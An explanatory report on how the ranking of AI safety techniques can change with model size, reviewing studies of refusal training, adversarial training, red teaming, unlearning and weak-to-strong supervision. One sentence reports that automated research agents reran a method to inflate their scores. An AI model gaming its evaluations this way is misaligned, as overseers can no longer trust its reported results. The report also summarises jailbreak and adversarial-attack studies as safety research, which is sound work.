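# Measuring progress in AI safety techniques when the best technique changes with model scale

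## What is measured, and how a change of ranking spoils the measurement

AI safety techniques are meant to make AI models safer or more robust. Some train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and others train it to resist attempts to trick it. As researchers publish new techniques, companies and governments have reason to ask how much better they are than those of a year ago. One way to measure this is to apply the leading technique from each year separately to the same model and compare how often the model misbehaves. The result can depend heavily on the choice of model, because a technique may beat its rivals on small models but lose to them on large ones. In that case, the comparison doesn't give a clear measure of progress.

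### Models, their size and the techniques

The models are neural networks, programs that learn from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, and these strengths are the model's parameters. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, they feed it enormous amounts of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model, either by giving it good answers to imitate or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or use consumes.

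From here on, scale means the size of a model, measured in parameters or training compute. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date, so frontier scale increases over time. Capability also depends on more than size. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during use, and less from size alone. Two models of equal size can therefore behave quite differently, so a result "at frontier scale" is always a result for particular models.

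Many safety techniques are forms of post-training, and researchers do most of the trial and error on small models because they are cheaper to train. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's stated belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's refusals). Each method had about 30 minutes on one chip to train a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters, which let the agents try 1,601 methods. Nobody could afford anywhere near that many attempts on the largest models.

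### How to score a technique

The simplest score is the failure rate, the share of test cases on which a model misbehaves. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, put 699 malicious questions to each model and had an automatic classifier judge each answer safe or unsafe, so a score of 15.74 in their tables means 110 unsafe answers. When the test is of the attacker rather than the model, the same share is called the attack success rate. *DACE* (2026), a paper on training attackers and defenders together, measures it over 320 harmful requests.

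A model that refuses every request would score a perfect zero on such a test but be useless. Researchers therefore check that a technique preserves the model's abilities, though this check can be loose. Chen and colleagues disqualified a method only if its score on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following fell by clearly more than chance would explain. With 200 to 300 questions per test, drops as large as 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten methods they reported, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

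Failure rates are awkward to compare across kinds of misbehaviour, since an untreated model may fail often on one test and seldom on another. Chen and colleagues therefore report the headroom closed:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Here the baseline is the untreated model's score and the optimum is a perfect score. A result of 1 means that the technique removed the whole problem, 0 that it changed nothing, and a negative number that it made matters worse. If the score is the share of test cases without a failure, the formula reduces to one minus the ratio of the treated model's failure rate to the untreated model's. A technique that cuts failures from 40% to 10% closes 75% of the headroom, and so does one that cuts them from 4% to 1%. The measure therefore doesn't show how often the untreated model failed, and it is unstable when those failures were rare. For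 example, a rise in failures from 2% to 3% gives −50%. Chen and colleagues avoided such cases by using only tests on which the untreated model scored below 0.9.

Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the same work, gives an example in which automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison was uneven because the humans submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing the result.

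### Four ways a gain can depend on scale

Suppose last year's technique leaves a failure rate of 20% on both small and frontier models. All the numbers in this example are invented. This year's technique can compare with last year's in four ways.

| Case | New technique, small models | New technique, frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gain | 10% | 10% |
| Shrinking gain | 5% | 15% |
| Growing gain | 15% | 5% |
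| Ranking reversal | 5% | 25% |

If one technique's gain over another is the same at every scale, a test at any scale gives the right answer for all the others. If the gain shrinks or grows with scale, a test on small models gives the wrong size of improvement for larger models but the right direction. The direction depends on the scale tested only when the ranking reverses.

Medical statisticians have long made the same distinction, but for groups of patients instead of model sizes. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, call it a quantitative interaction when a treatment helps every group of patients but by different amounts, and a qualitative interaction when it helps one group but has no effect on another or harms it. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* uses a narrower definition, in which one treatment is superior for some patients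 and its rival is superior for the rest. This definition is a better fit for comparing two techniques.

Whether a technique's gain is equal at two model scales can depend on whether gains are compared as ratios or as differences. In a British trial that White and Elbourne analyse, ultrasound scans cut the share of infants who received hip treatment from 97% to 68% in one group and from 32% to 28% in another. The two effects did not differ significantly as ratios (P = 0.14), but they did as differences, 28 percentage points against 4 (P < 0.001). Similarly, if the old technique leaves a failure rate of 40% on small models and 10% on frontier models, and the new one halves both, the gain is equal as a ratio but shrinks from 20 points to 5 as a difference. White and Elbourne point out that changing the measure can usually remove a quantitative interaction, in which the effect varies in size,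 but never a qualitative one, in which it changes direction. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes the same point for genetics, where a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another does so whatever units are used to record the trait. So if a ranking reversal between techniques is real, changing the measure will not remove it.

### How noise imitates a reversal

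It is often hard to tell whether a reversal in ranking is real. A reversal consists of two comparisons with opposite signs, which chance can easily produce. If two techniques are equally good at both scales, their measured order will change between the scales half the time. A study of eight equally good techniques contains 28 pairs, so about 14 of them should swap places by chance. Even if one technique is truly better at both scales, by an amount equal to the standard error of the comparison (its typical chance deviation), the measured order changes in roughly 27% of cases.

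Some of the noise comes from the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the test contains only a sample of the possible questions. The two variances add up to the total variance. For a score p on N questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). A score near 50% on a test with 164 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, and two models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant. Comparing the models question by question, and averaging several answers to each, can reduce the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. Published error bars tend to be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical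 evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant.

Training adds noise that more test questions cannot reduce. Each training run starts from a seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data, and the same recipe with a different seed produces a different model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that this variation was about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points expected from a 1,000-item test. The variation may also differ between scales. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, which also documents a reversal on mathematics problems, Li (2026) trained models with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The standard deviation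 between seeds was 0.61 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.01 at 3 billion, though the second figure comes from only two runs. Li also found that a software fault had kept the data in the same order whatever the seed, so most of the supposedly separate runs had been identical and showed no variation.

Nguyen and colleagues document a case in which noise produced a false change of order between two safety techniques. Both techniques, RepNoise and their own BECON, aim to make a model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. With one seed, BECON had far fewer failures after 5 or 10 passes of hostile training data, but RepNoise had fewer after 20 passes, 15.74% against 27.47%. The ranking appeared to reverse as the attack grew stronger, rather than as the model grew larger. The gap at 20 passes, measured on 699 questions, is more than five standard errors if one counts only the variation from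 the choice of questions. Yet two more seeds gave RepNoise failure rates of 44.35% and 36.91%, while BECON stayed near 25%. The averages over all three seeds are 32.33% for RepNoise and 25.55% for BECON, the opposite order. This order is also uncertain, because the RepNoise results vary so much that the standard error of their average (about 8.6 points) exceeds the difference. The comparison at 50 passes, where RepNoise also led on the first seed, was not repeated with other seeds.

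Differences between techniques can be much larger than the noise. In *DACE*, the main safety margins are one to two orders of magnitude larger than the spread between three seeds, and the paper dismisses the smaller orderings on other measures as noise. But *DACE* repeats runs only on one 7-billion-parameter model, not on the 14-billion-parameter model in the same study. A claim that the ranking reverses with scale would need repeated runs at both model sizes.

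Selecting the best technique also biases the comparison in one direction. The "best technique" on small models is usually the winner among many noisy attempts, so its score is, on average, too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results, where each top score is the best of roughly 150. Some of their agents even exploited this by rerunning the same method to try to get a higher score. A single fresh test of the winner on a large model does not have this upward bias. The gain therefore appears to shrink or reverse with scale, even though part of the decline is due only to the inflated score on small models.

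Convincing evidence of a reversal thus requires one technique to win clearly at one scale and its rival to win clearly at the other, each over several training runs. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that the usual tests for qualitative interactions have little power, so a study that finds no reversal may have been too small to detect one.

### One example with two answers

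The last row of the earlier table, with an untreated model added, will serve as the standing example. It is invented throughout.

| | Small models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, untreated | 40% | 40% |
| Failure rate, old technique | 20% | 20% |
| Failure rate, new technique | 5% | 25% |
| Headroom closed, old technique | 50% | 50% |
| Headroom closed, new technique | 87.5% | 37.5% |

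Have safety techniques progressed? Someone who runs small models can answer "yes, fourfold", since failures fell from 20% to 5%. Someone who runs frontier models can answer "no, it got worse", since failures rose from 20% to 25%. Both have read the table correctly. Better data would not settle the matter between them, and the example assumes enough test cases and training runs to make noise negligible. (In practice the two answers are not equally easy to establish. Counting only the choice of questions, about 36 test cases suffice to make the gap on small models significant, and the gap on frontier models takes about 530.)

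A frontier developer can keep using the old technique, so the best that anyone can do at that scale is still 20%. This softens the second answer from "worse" to "no better", but the two answers still disagree. Averaging across scales doesn't resolve the disagreement without an argument for the weights. If small and frontier models count equally, the new technique leaves 15% and looks like progress, but if frontier models make up nine tenths of the total, it leaves 23% and does not.

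A common safeguard would also fail to detect the problem. Chen and colleagues tried their winning methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had trained on, and the gains held. This is good evidence that the methods still work at the larger size, but it only compares them with an untreated model. The new technique in the table would pass the same check, because it cuts failures on frontier models from 40% to 25%. Only a comparison with the old technique at frontier scale would show that the new one has lost its lead.

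Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar problem. They must compare prices at two dates, even though the goods on sale, the amounts people buy and the quality of the goods have all changed in between. For safety techniques, the models, the importance of each model size and the tests change in much the same way, so price statistics are a reasonable place to look for methods.

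## Alignment and robustness techniques whose order changed with model size

This report's running example is hypothetical, but researchers have compared real techniques at several model sizes. In one study, which used mathematics problems, almost the whole ranking reversed with model size. Safety studies have found gains that grow or shrink with model size, but so far none has found a convincing reversal.

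### A near-complete reversal on school mathematics

Li trained open Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The study covers about 240 training runs and eight post-training algorithms, which share code, data and settings as far as possible. A hundred of those runs compare 20 variants of a single algorithm at 1.5 billion parameters.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse answers, using a frozen copy of the original model as a reference. SimPO learns from the same kind of pairs but drops the frozen copy and corrects for answer length. In online reinforcement learning (online RL), the model generates its own answers during training and is rewarded for correct ones. IPO and KTO are closely related to DPO, but IPO uses a different training objective and KTO learns from single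 answers marked good or bad.

The scores below are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems. B stands for billion parameters, and a dash marks a missing result.

| Technique | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
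| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| Online RL (best version) | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

Li reports "a complete ranking inversion" among the five offline techniques. SimPO ranks last at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but first at 7 billion, while SFT ranks first at 1.5 billion and last at 7 billion.

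Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures how complete it is. For every pair of techniques, one checks whether the order is the same at both sizes. If C pairs keep their order and D pairs swap, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A Kendall's τ of 1 means two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are opposite. Of the ten pairs that five techniques form, only one keeps its order between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, IPO ahead of KTO, so τ = (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, a nearly complete reversal. Two random rankings of five techniques would disagree at least this strongly in 5 cases out of 120, or about 4%.

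Kendall's τ counts every swap in rank equally, regardless of the difference in scores. SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points at 7 billion parameters, but the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 1.4, so that swap could be due to chance. The gaps between SFT and SimPO are much larger. SFT leads by 15.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters and trails by 9.4 at 7 billion, and both gaps exceed six standard errors, calculated the same way.

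Much of that swap comes from answer format. The main results use strict marking, which accepts an answer only in the expected form. Lenient marking extracts a number from the text however the model presents it, which usually raises a score but can lower it by picking up the wrong number. At 7 billion parameters, lenient marking lowers SimPO from 85.8 to 81.0 and raises SFT from 76.4 to 80.3, leaving them practically tied. With lenient marking at both sizes, four of the ten pairs keep their order and τ is only −0.2.

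SFT and DPO swap order under both strict and lenient marking. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT leads by 5.3 points under strict marking and 5.8 under lenient marking, although the lenient figure comes from runs made before Li repaired the seeding fault. At 7 billion, DPO leads by 7.4 points under strict marking and 4.7 under lenient marking. This is the study's best evidence of a true reversal, but it is also limited, because Li repaired the fault only at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The ten runs at 7 billion therefore amount to about five distinct ones, one for each technique. If single runs there varied by 2 points, as DPO's did at 3 billion, the strict gap would be about 2.3 standard errors and the lenient gap about 1.5.

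The training method also changed with model size. Li trained all the parameters of the smaller models but used LoRA at 7 billion, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Li's hardware could not handle full training at that size. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li ran both methods at 3 billion parameters. SimPO scored 6.9 with either method, SFT scored 18.4 with full training and 18.0 with LoRA, and DPO scored 14.4 with full training and 16.0 with LoRA. These results make LoRA an unlikely cause, but they are not conclusive because scores at 3 billion parameters mostly reflect format. The untrained model scores 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% under lenient marking.

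Online RL, which performed best overall at 1.5 billion parameters, needs two chips per run and has no results at the two larger sizes. The study therefore does not show which of the eight algorithms is best at 7 billion parameters.

The ranking also does not carry over to other tests. Five techniques that differ by 19.3 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters differ by only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of problems. A ranking that disappears between two mathematics tests is a poor guide to rankings on safety, and 7 billion parameters is far below frontier scale. Li shows only that the order of post-training techniques can change within a fivefold range of model sizes, after staying fairly stable at smaller sizes.

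### Robustness, and which cost to count

Researchers have tested robustness to attack, a safety outcome, over a much wider range of model sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained most of these models as classifiers, for instance to detect spam email. Automated attacks then added text to the inputs to cause mistakes. The attack success rate covers only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, so mistakes it makes without an attack don't count against its robustness. The main results for classifiers are medians over at least three seeds.

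Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of words, size made no visible difference.

Other work on language models also finds that size has no fixed effect on safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) finds no consistent relation, though in most open model families the larger models tend to be more vulnerable to attack. The direction of the effect can also depend on the environment. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) covers 11 models trained by reinforcement learning in environments where harmful behaviour can earn reward. Larger models exploited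 this less in simulated therapy conversations (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more in two other environments (0.81 and 0.72). According to *aiXamine* (2026), post-training matters more than size, and models built on the same base often differ more in safety than models from different developers. The untreated model's failure rate can therefore change with size in ways that are hard to predict, so a technique with the same failure rate at every size can show a gain that grows, shrinks or varies irregularly.

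Howe and colleagues then applied adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs with the correct labels. In each round they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds of adversarial training but used more compute. Each example takes roughly ten times as much compute on a model with ten times the parameters, so the larger model would have to need only a tenth of the examples to match the smaller model's total compute, and it needed more than that. A developer short of attack examples would therefore conclude that adversarial training works better on large models, while one short of compute would conclude that it works better on small ones.

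Larger models' advantage in rounds comes partly from starting out more robust. Where they did start more robust, they kept their lead but did not widen it. Howe and colleagues judge that large and small models benefited about proportionally, which is the closest result in the literature to an equal gain at every size.

The pattern changed when the attack in the test differed from the one in training:

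- After training on a weak attack, small models became noticeably more resistant to a strong one, whose success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models benefited less, so the gain shrank with size.
- After training on a strong attack, larger models kept most of their robustness when the added text moved to a slightly different position in the input. Smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving, so the gain grew with size.
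- When the added text moved to the start of the input, the training helped no model reliably. This last test used a single seed because of its cost.

The gain from one defence can therefore stay the same, shrink or grow as models get larger, depending on the attack used to test it. The strength of the attack also matters. When attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attacker came out ahead at every model size studied, though by less against larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually have the advantage if this trend continues beyond the sizes they tested.

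Most of the evidence concerns classifiers rather than models that write free text. The study tests only one defence, adversarial training, so it can show that the value of a defence varies with model size, but not whether the ranking of defences changes.

### Earlier cases, from 2021 to 2023

The idea that alignment techniques might scale differently predates both studies. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021) compared ways of training models on human judgements. Ranked preference modelling, in which a model learns to score better answers above worse ones, did much better than imitating good answers. It also often improved faster with model size, which widened its lead but did not change the order of the techniques.

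*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that a side effect of training, its effect on a model's other abilities, changed sign with model size. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, a "preference model" learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is then trained to maximise the preference model's score. The study measured abilities by average accuracy on seven language tests, which included general knowledge and science questions.

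When the models answered without worked examples, RLHF lowered the accuracy of small models and raised that of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. When the question came with examples, RLHF left the large models' accuracy about the same. Bai and colleagues call the loss an "alignment tax" and the improvement an "alignment bonus", and they warn in a footnote that extrapolating from small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions. If "RLHF" and "no RLHF" count as two techniques, their order on capability reversed with model size. This matters for safety research because a technique that seems to harm capability too much in small models may do no harm in large ones. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, RLHF helped large models, and the gain grew with size.

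Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, came closer to a race between safety techniques. They hired 324 people to hold conversations with AI models and try to make them behave badly, a practice called red teaming, and collected 38,961 attempts. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters and came in four types:

- a plain language model with one example conversation to turn it into a chatbot;
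- a model prompted with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- a prompted model with rejection sampling, which generates 16 answers and keeps the two that a preference model rates least harmful;
- a model trained with RLHF.

Models using rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size, partly because their answers tended to be evasive. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no clear trend. At 52 billion parameters, the largest size in the study, RLHF had caught up with rejection sampling. If both trends had continued, RLHF would have overtaken rejection sampling on a larger model, but the study did not test one.

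Even RLHF's improvement with size depends on the measure. Harmlessness scores improve with size, but they come from the preference model that the RLHF models were trained to score well on. The attackers' own ratings of their success show no clear trend with size. Those ratings are also noisy. When reviewers re-rated a sample of the conversations, agreement was only poor to fair, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 (1 is perfect agreement). About 80% of the attempts came from some 50 people, though Ganguli and colleagues found the same main results after allowing for differences between attackers.

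Their data also contain the nearest thing to a reversal on a safety outcome. At 52 billion parameters, and only there, the plain model appeared less harmful than the prompted one. This was surprising because earlier tests with fixed questions had found the prompt effective, especially on models of that size. But the difference was small, the attackers' ratings did not confirm it, and the prompted model had no clear lead at the smaller sizes, so neither model was clearly better at either end of the size range.

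It is also hard to find a trend with only three sizes. Howe and colleagues criticize the 2022 study for this, and they responded in part by using ten Pythia models in their own work.

The next case comes from research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated the situation with two models from the GPT-4 family. A small "teacher" labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a larger "student" trains on those labels. The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

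gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. The formula is the same as the one for headroom closed, except that the teacher replaces the untreated model and the ceiling replaces a perfect score.

The simplest technique trains the student directly on the teacher's labels. An alternative adds a "confidence loss", a term in the training objective that favours confident predictions even where they contradict the teacher's labels. Across 22 language tasks, the confidence loss did slightly worse than simple training when the student was small. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Which technique did better therefore depended on the gap in size between teacher and student, rather than on the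 size of one model alone.

The advantage for large students is much too large to be noise. The disadvantage for small students is slight and is a median over widely varying tasks, so this half of the reversal is much less certain. Both results are for accuracy on ordinary language tasks, a proxy for the supervision problem that does not measure harmful behaviour. Burns and colleagues found no technique that worked in every setting. For example, passing labels up through intermediate-sized models helped on chess puzzles, especially with large students, but helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in predicting human preferences.

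A follow-up, *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), applied the confidence loss to the much older and smaller GPT-2 models, using data about harmless answers, which is more relevant to safety than the earlier data. The loss helped slightly. This is consistent with the loss having a small benefit on small models, but doesn't support the idea that it hurts them.

### Safety comparisons in 2025 and 2026

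More recent studies often test several model sizes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports the largest change among them, an advantage that grew with model size. It modified DPO so that training moves from easy pairs of answers to hard ones in three stages, and compared this version with standard DPO on Qwen3 models. On harmful requests unlike those in training, the staged version's rate of harmful responses was lower than standard DPO's by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. The gap widened because standard DPO's rate rose with model size, while the staged version's stayed between 2% and 8%.

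This result comes from one seed per size and one model family. In the main experiment, which used three seeds, the average gain was 24.8 points on Qwen3-8B but only 8.2 on LLaMA-3-8B and 7.7 on Yi-1.5-9B. The gain thus varies by 17 points among models of nearly equal size, more than half of its change between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Kumar and colleagues studied size in the family where standard DPO does worst, and the gain may grow less with size in the other two.

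*StepSafe* (2026) trains models to intervene when a task becomes unsafe, and its benefit was smaller on the larger model. Training raised the paper's summary score by 24.5 points at 4 billion parameters and by 18.5 at 8 billion. The benefit shrank more sharply for the attack success rate, which fell from 33.3% to 27.6% on the smaller model but only from 22.7% to 21.7% on the larger one. These comparisons are only with untrained models, not with a rival method.

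In two other studies the new technique stayed ahead of its rivals at every size:

- *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a form of reinforcement learning that had the lowest average safety error on five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It cut the error of the original models by between 15.6 and 30.4 points, so the order was stable but the gain was not.
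- *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds reflections on safety to the pretraining text. On four models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, this gave a lower attack success rate than safety training applied only afterwards. The rival improved quickly with size at recognising unsafe content, however, and the gap on that task narrowed without closing.

*AdaSteer* (2025) likewise reports that its defence helps at every model size tried. It uses steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs instead of retraining it. In two other studies of steering, the gap between the methods compared was wider on the larger models. In *AxBench* (2025), the best steering method was competitive with a plain written instruction on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but well behind it at 9 billion. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a new way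 of training steering methods to suppress a chosen concept in a model's answers. It tied with the older way on Gemma-2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters and beat it on Gemma-3 models of 12 and 27 billion. The larger models were also from a newer generation, so either size or generation could be the cause. The concepts in both studies are mostly harmless, such as apple trees, so the results are indirect evidence about safety.

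The evidence is thinnest for unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) says its authors knew of no systematic study of how model size affects unlearning. One reason is that testing large models takes a lot of hardware. In *UCD* (2025), leading competing techniques ran on a 13-billion-parameter model but ran out of memory at 70 billion, even with eight high-end chips, which left the paper's new technique ahead by default. Including them in the 70-billion-parameter ranking would take more hardware and might change the order.

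For unlearning, the choice of test matters as much as it does for robustness. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) finds, over three seeds, that larger models more successfully stop answering the targeted questions while keeping related biographical information. Unlearning therefore appears to improve with model size when the test covers only those questions, but to get harder when the aim is to erase the underlying knowledge. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) documents unlearning techniques for image classifiers that do well on a small dataset and much worse on a large one, but this is a change with dataset size rather than model size.

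### How many true reversals there are

The table sorts the main comparisons into the four kinds, with reversals first. Where a study compares a technique with no treatment, "no treatment" counts as the rival.

| Source | Comparison | Outcome | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | SFT and DPO | School mathematics | Reversal |
| Bai and colleagues | RLHF and no RLHF | Capability | Reversal |
| Burns and colleagues | Confidence loss and simple training | Accuracy on language tasks | Reversal, weak at the small end |
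| Askell and colleagues | Preference modelling and imitation | Human judgements | Growing gain |
| Wu and colleagues | New and old steering objective | Concept suppression | Growing gain |
| *AxBench* | Written instruction and steering | Concept steering | Growing gain |
| Ganguli and colleagues | RLHF and plain model | Safety | Growing gain on one of two measures |
| Kumar and colleagues | Staged and standard DPO | Safety | Growing gain |
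| Ganguli and colleagues | Rejection sampling and RLHF | Safety | Shrinking gain, ending in a tie |
| *StepSafe* | Trained and untrained model | Safety | Shrinking gain |
| *Beyond Safe Data* | Safety in pretraining and only afterwards | Safety | Shrinking gain on one task |
| *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* | New method and its rivals | Safety | Order held, gain uneven |
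| Howe and colleagues | Adversarial training and none | Safety | Roughly equal gain, if the attack stays the same |

Three of the thirteen comparisons are reversals, in which one technique clearly won at one model size and another clearly won at a different size. None of the three measured a safety outcome.

This zero is weak evidence that safety rankings are stable. Several of the safety comparisons come from papers that introduce the winning technique, and a technique that lost its lead on the largest model would have made a less attractive paper. Li, who had no new algorithm to promote, found that the ranking changed. Many of the safety studies also have only one run per size, which is too few to establish a reversal. None of the safety comparisons in the table has gone beyond 14 billion parameters since the 52-billion-parameter models of 2022, so a change of order between 14 billion parameters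 and frontier scale would have gone unseen.

Unequal gains have much firmer support, since they appear in most of the safety comparisons.

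## Why curves cross: a technique's gain as a function of scale

If one technique's advantage over another shrinks as models grow, the ranking may eventually reverse. Whether that happens depends on how each technique's failure rate changes with scale. A simple formula for those changes shows which kinds of improvement can reverse.

### The crossing point

Suppose that a technique's failure rate f falls as a power of training compute C:

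f = a·C^(−b)

The constant a is the failure rate at one unit of compute. The exponent b sets how quickly failures fall, since ten times the compute multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−b) from any starting point. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line, where a sets the height and b sets the steepness. Curves of this kind closely fit pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Failure rates are less regular, so for safety the formula is only a working assumption.

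Two techniques are equally good where a1·C^(−b1) = a2·C^(−b2). Solving for C gives the crossing point:

C* = (a2/a1)^(1/(b2 − b1))

Suppose a hypothetical old technique leaves a failure rate of 40·C^(−0.1) percent at scale C, and a new one leaves 80·C^(−0.2) percent. The two rates are equal when C^0.1 = 2, so the curves cross at C* = 2^10 = 1,024.

| Compute | Failure rate, old technique | Failure rate, new technique |
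|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 1,024 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 5% |

The new technique is twice as bad as the old one at one unit of compute and about twice as good at a million. In the running example, the new technique is ahead on small models instead, which is the same case with the two labels swapped.

Changing only the constant never reverses a ranking. If the new technique left 20·C^(−0.1) percent, it would halve failures at every scale, and the two lines would be parallel.

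A change in the exponent always produces a crossing somewhere, because two straight lines with different slopes must meet. But the crossing may lie at a scale nobody will ever use, and its position is very sensitive to the exponents. If the new technique's exponent were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the crossing would move from about a thousand units of compute to about a million. Raising the technique's constant by a tenth instead, from 80 to 88, would move the crossing to about 2,700.

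Curves can also cross because of a floor, a failure rate that no amount of compute removes. If two techniques have different floors, the one with the lower floor will have the lower failure rate given enough compute, even if its failure rate falls more slowly.

### The gain measured in compute

Researchers who study AI capabilities often express an improvement as a reduction in the compute needed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, g(C), such that the new technique using compute C/g(C) matches the old technique using compute C. A gain of 3 means the new technique needs a third of the compute.

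In the example, g solves 40·C^(−0.1) = 80·(C/g)^(−0.2), which gives

g(C) = C^0.5/32

At one unit of compute the gain is 1/32, so the new technique needs 32 times as much compute as the old one. At the crossing point it is 1. At a million units it is about 31, because the new technique reaches the old one's failure rate of 10% with only 32,000 units. The general formula is

g(C) = (a1/a2)^(1/b2) · C^(1 − b1/b2)

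If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain is scale-neutral, meaning it is the same at every scale.

When a gain isn't scale-neutral, reporting it requires specifying an amount of compute and which technique uses it. The gain of 31 is measured from an old-technique model trained with a million units. If the new technique uses the million units instead, the old one needs 977 million to match it, so the gain is 977. Both figures correctly describe the same two curves.

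Many estimates of progress in AI capabilities avoid this complication by assuming that gains are scale-neutral. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption for benchmark scores. In its main model, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and better algorithms raise the whole line by the same amount. Its appendix notes that progress might instead tilt the line, making the gain larger for larger compute budgets, and leaves testing this to future work.

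### From LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues provide the best-measured case of a tilt. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design that the Transformer replaced after 2017. They trained both at many sizes, tuned the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) separately for each design, and fitted power laws to the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9.

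As compute grew, the Transformer's loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 and the LSTM's with 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the loss to 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to bring it to 2.5 above the floor. This ratio is the Transformer's gain, and it is about 77 when extrapolated to the compute typical of 2017. With these exponents, the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

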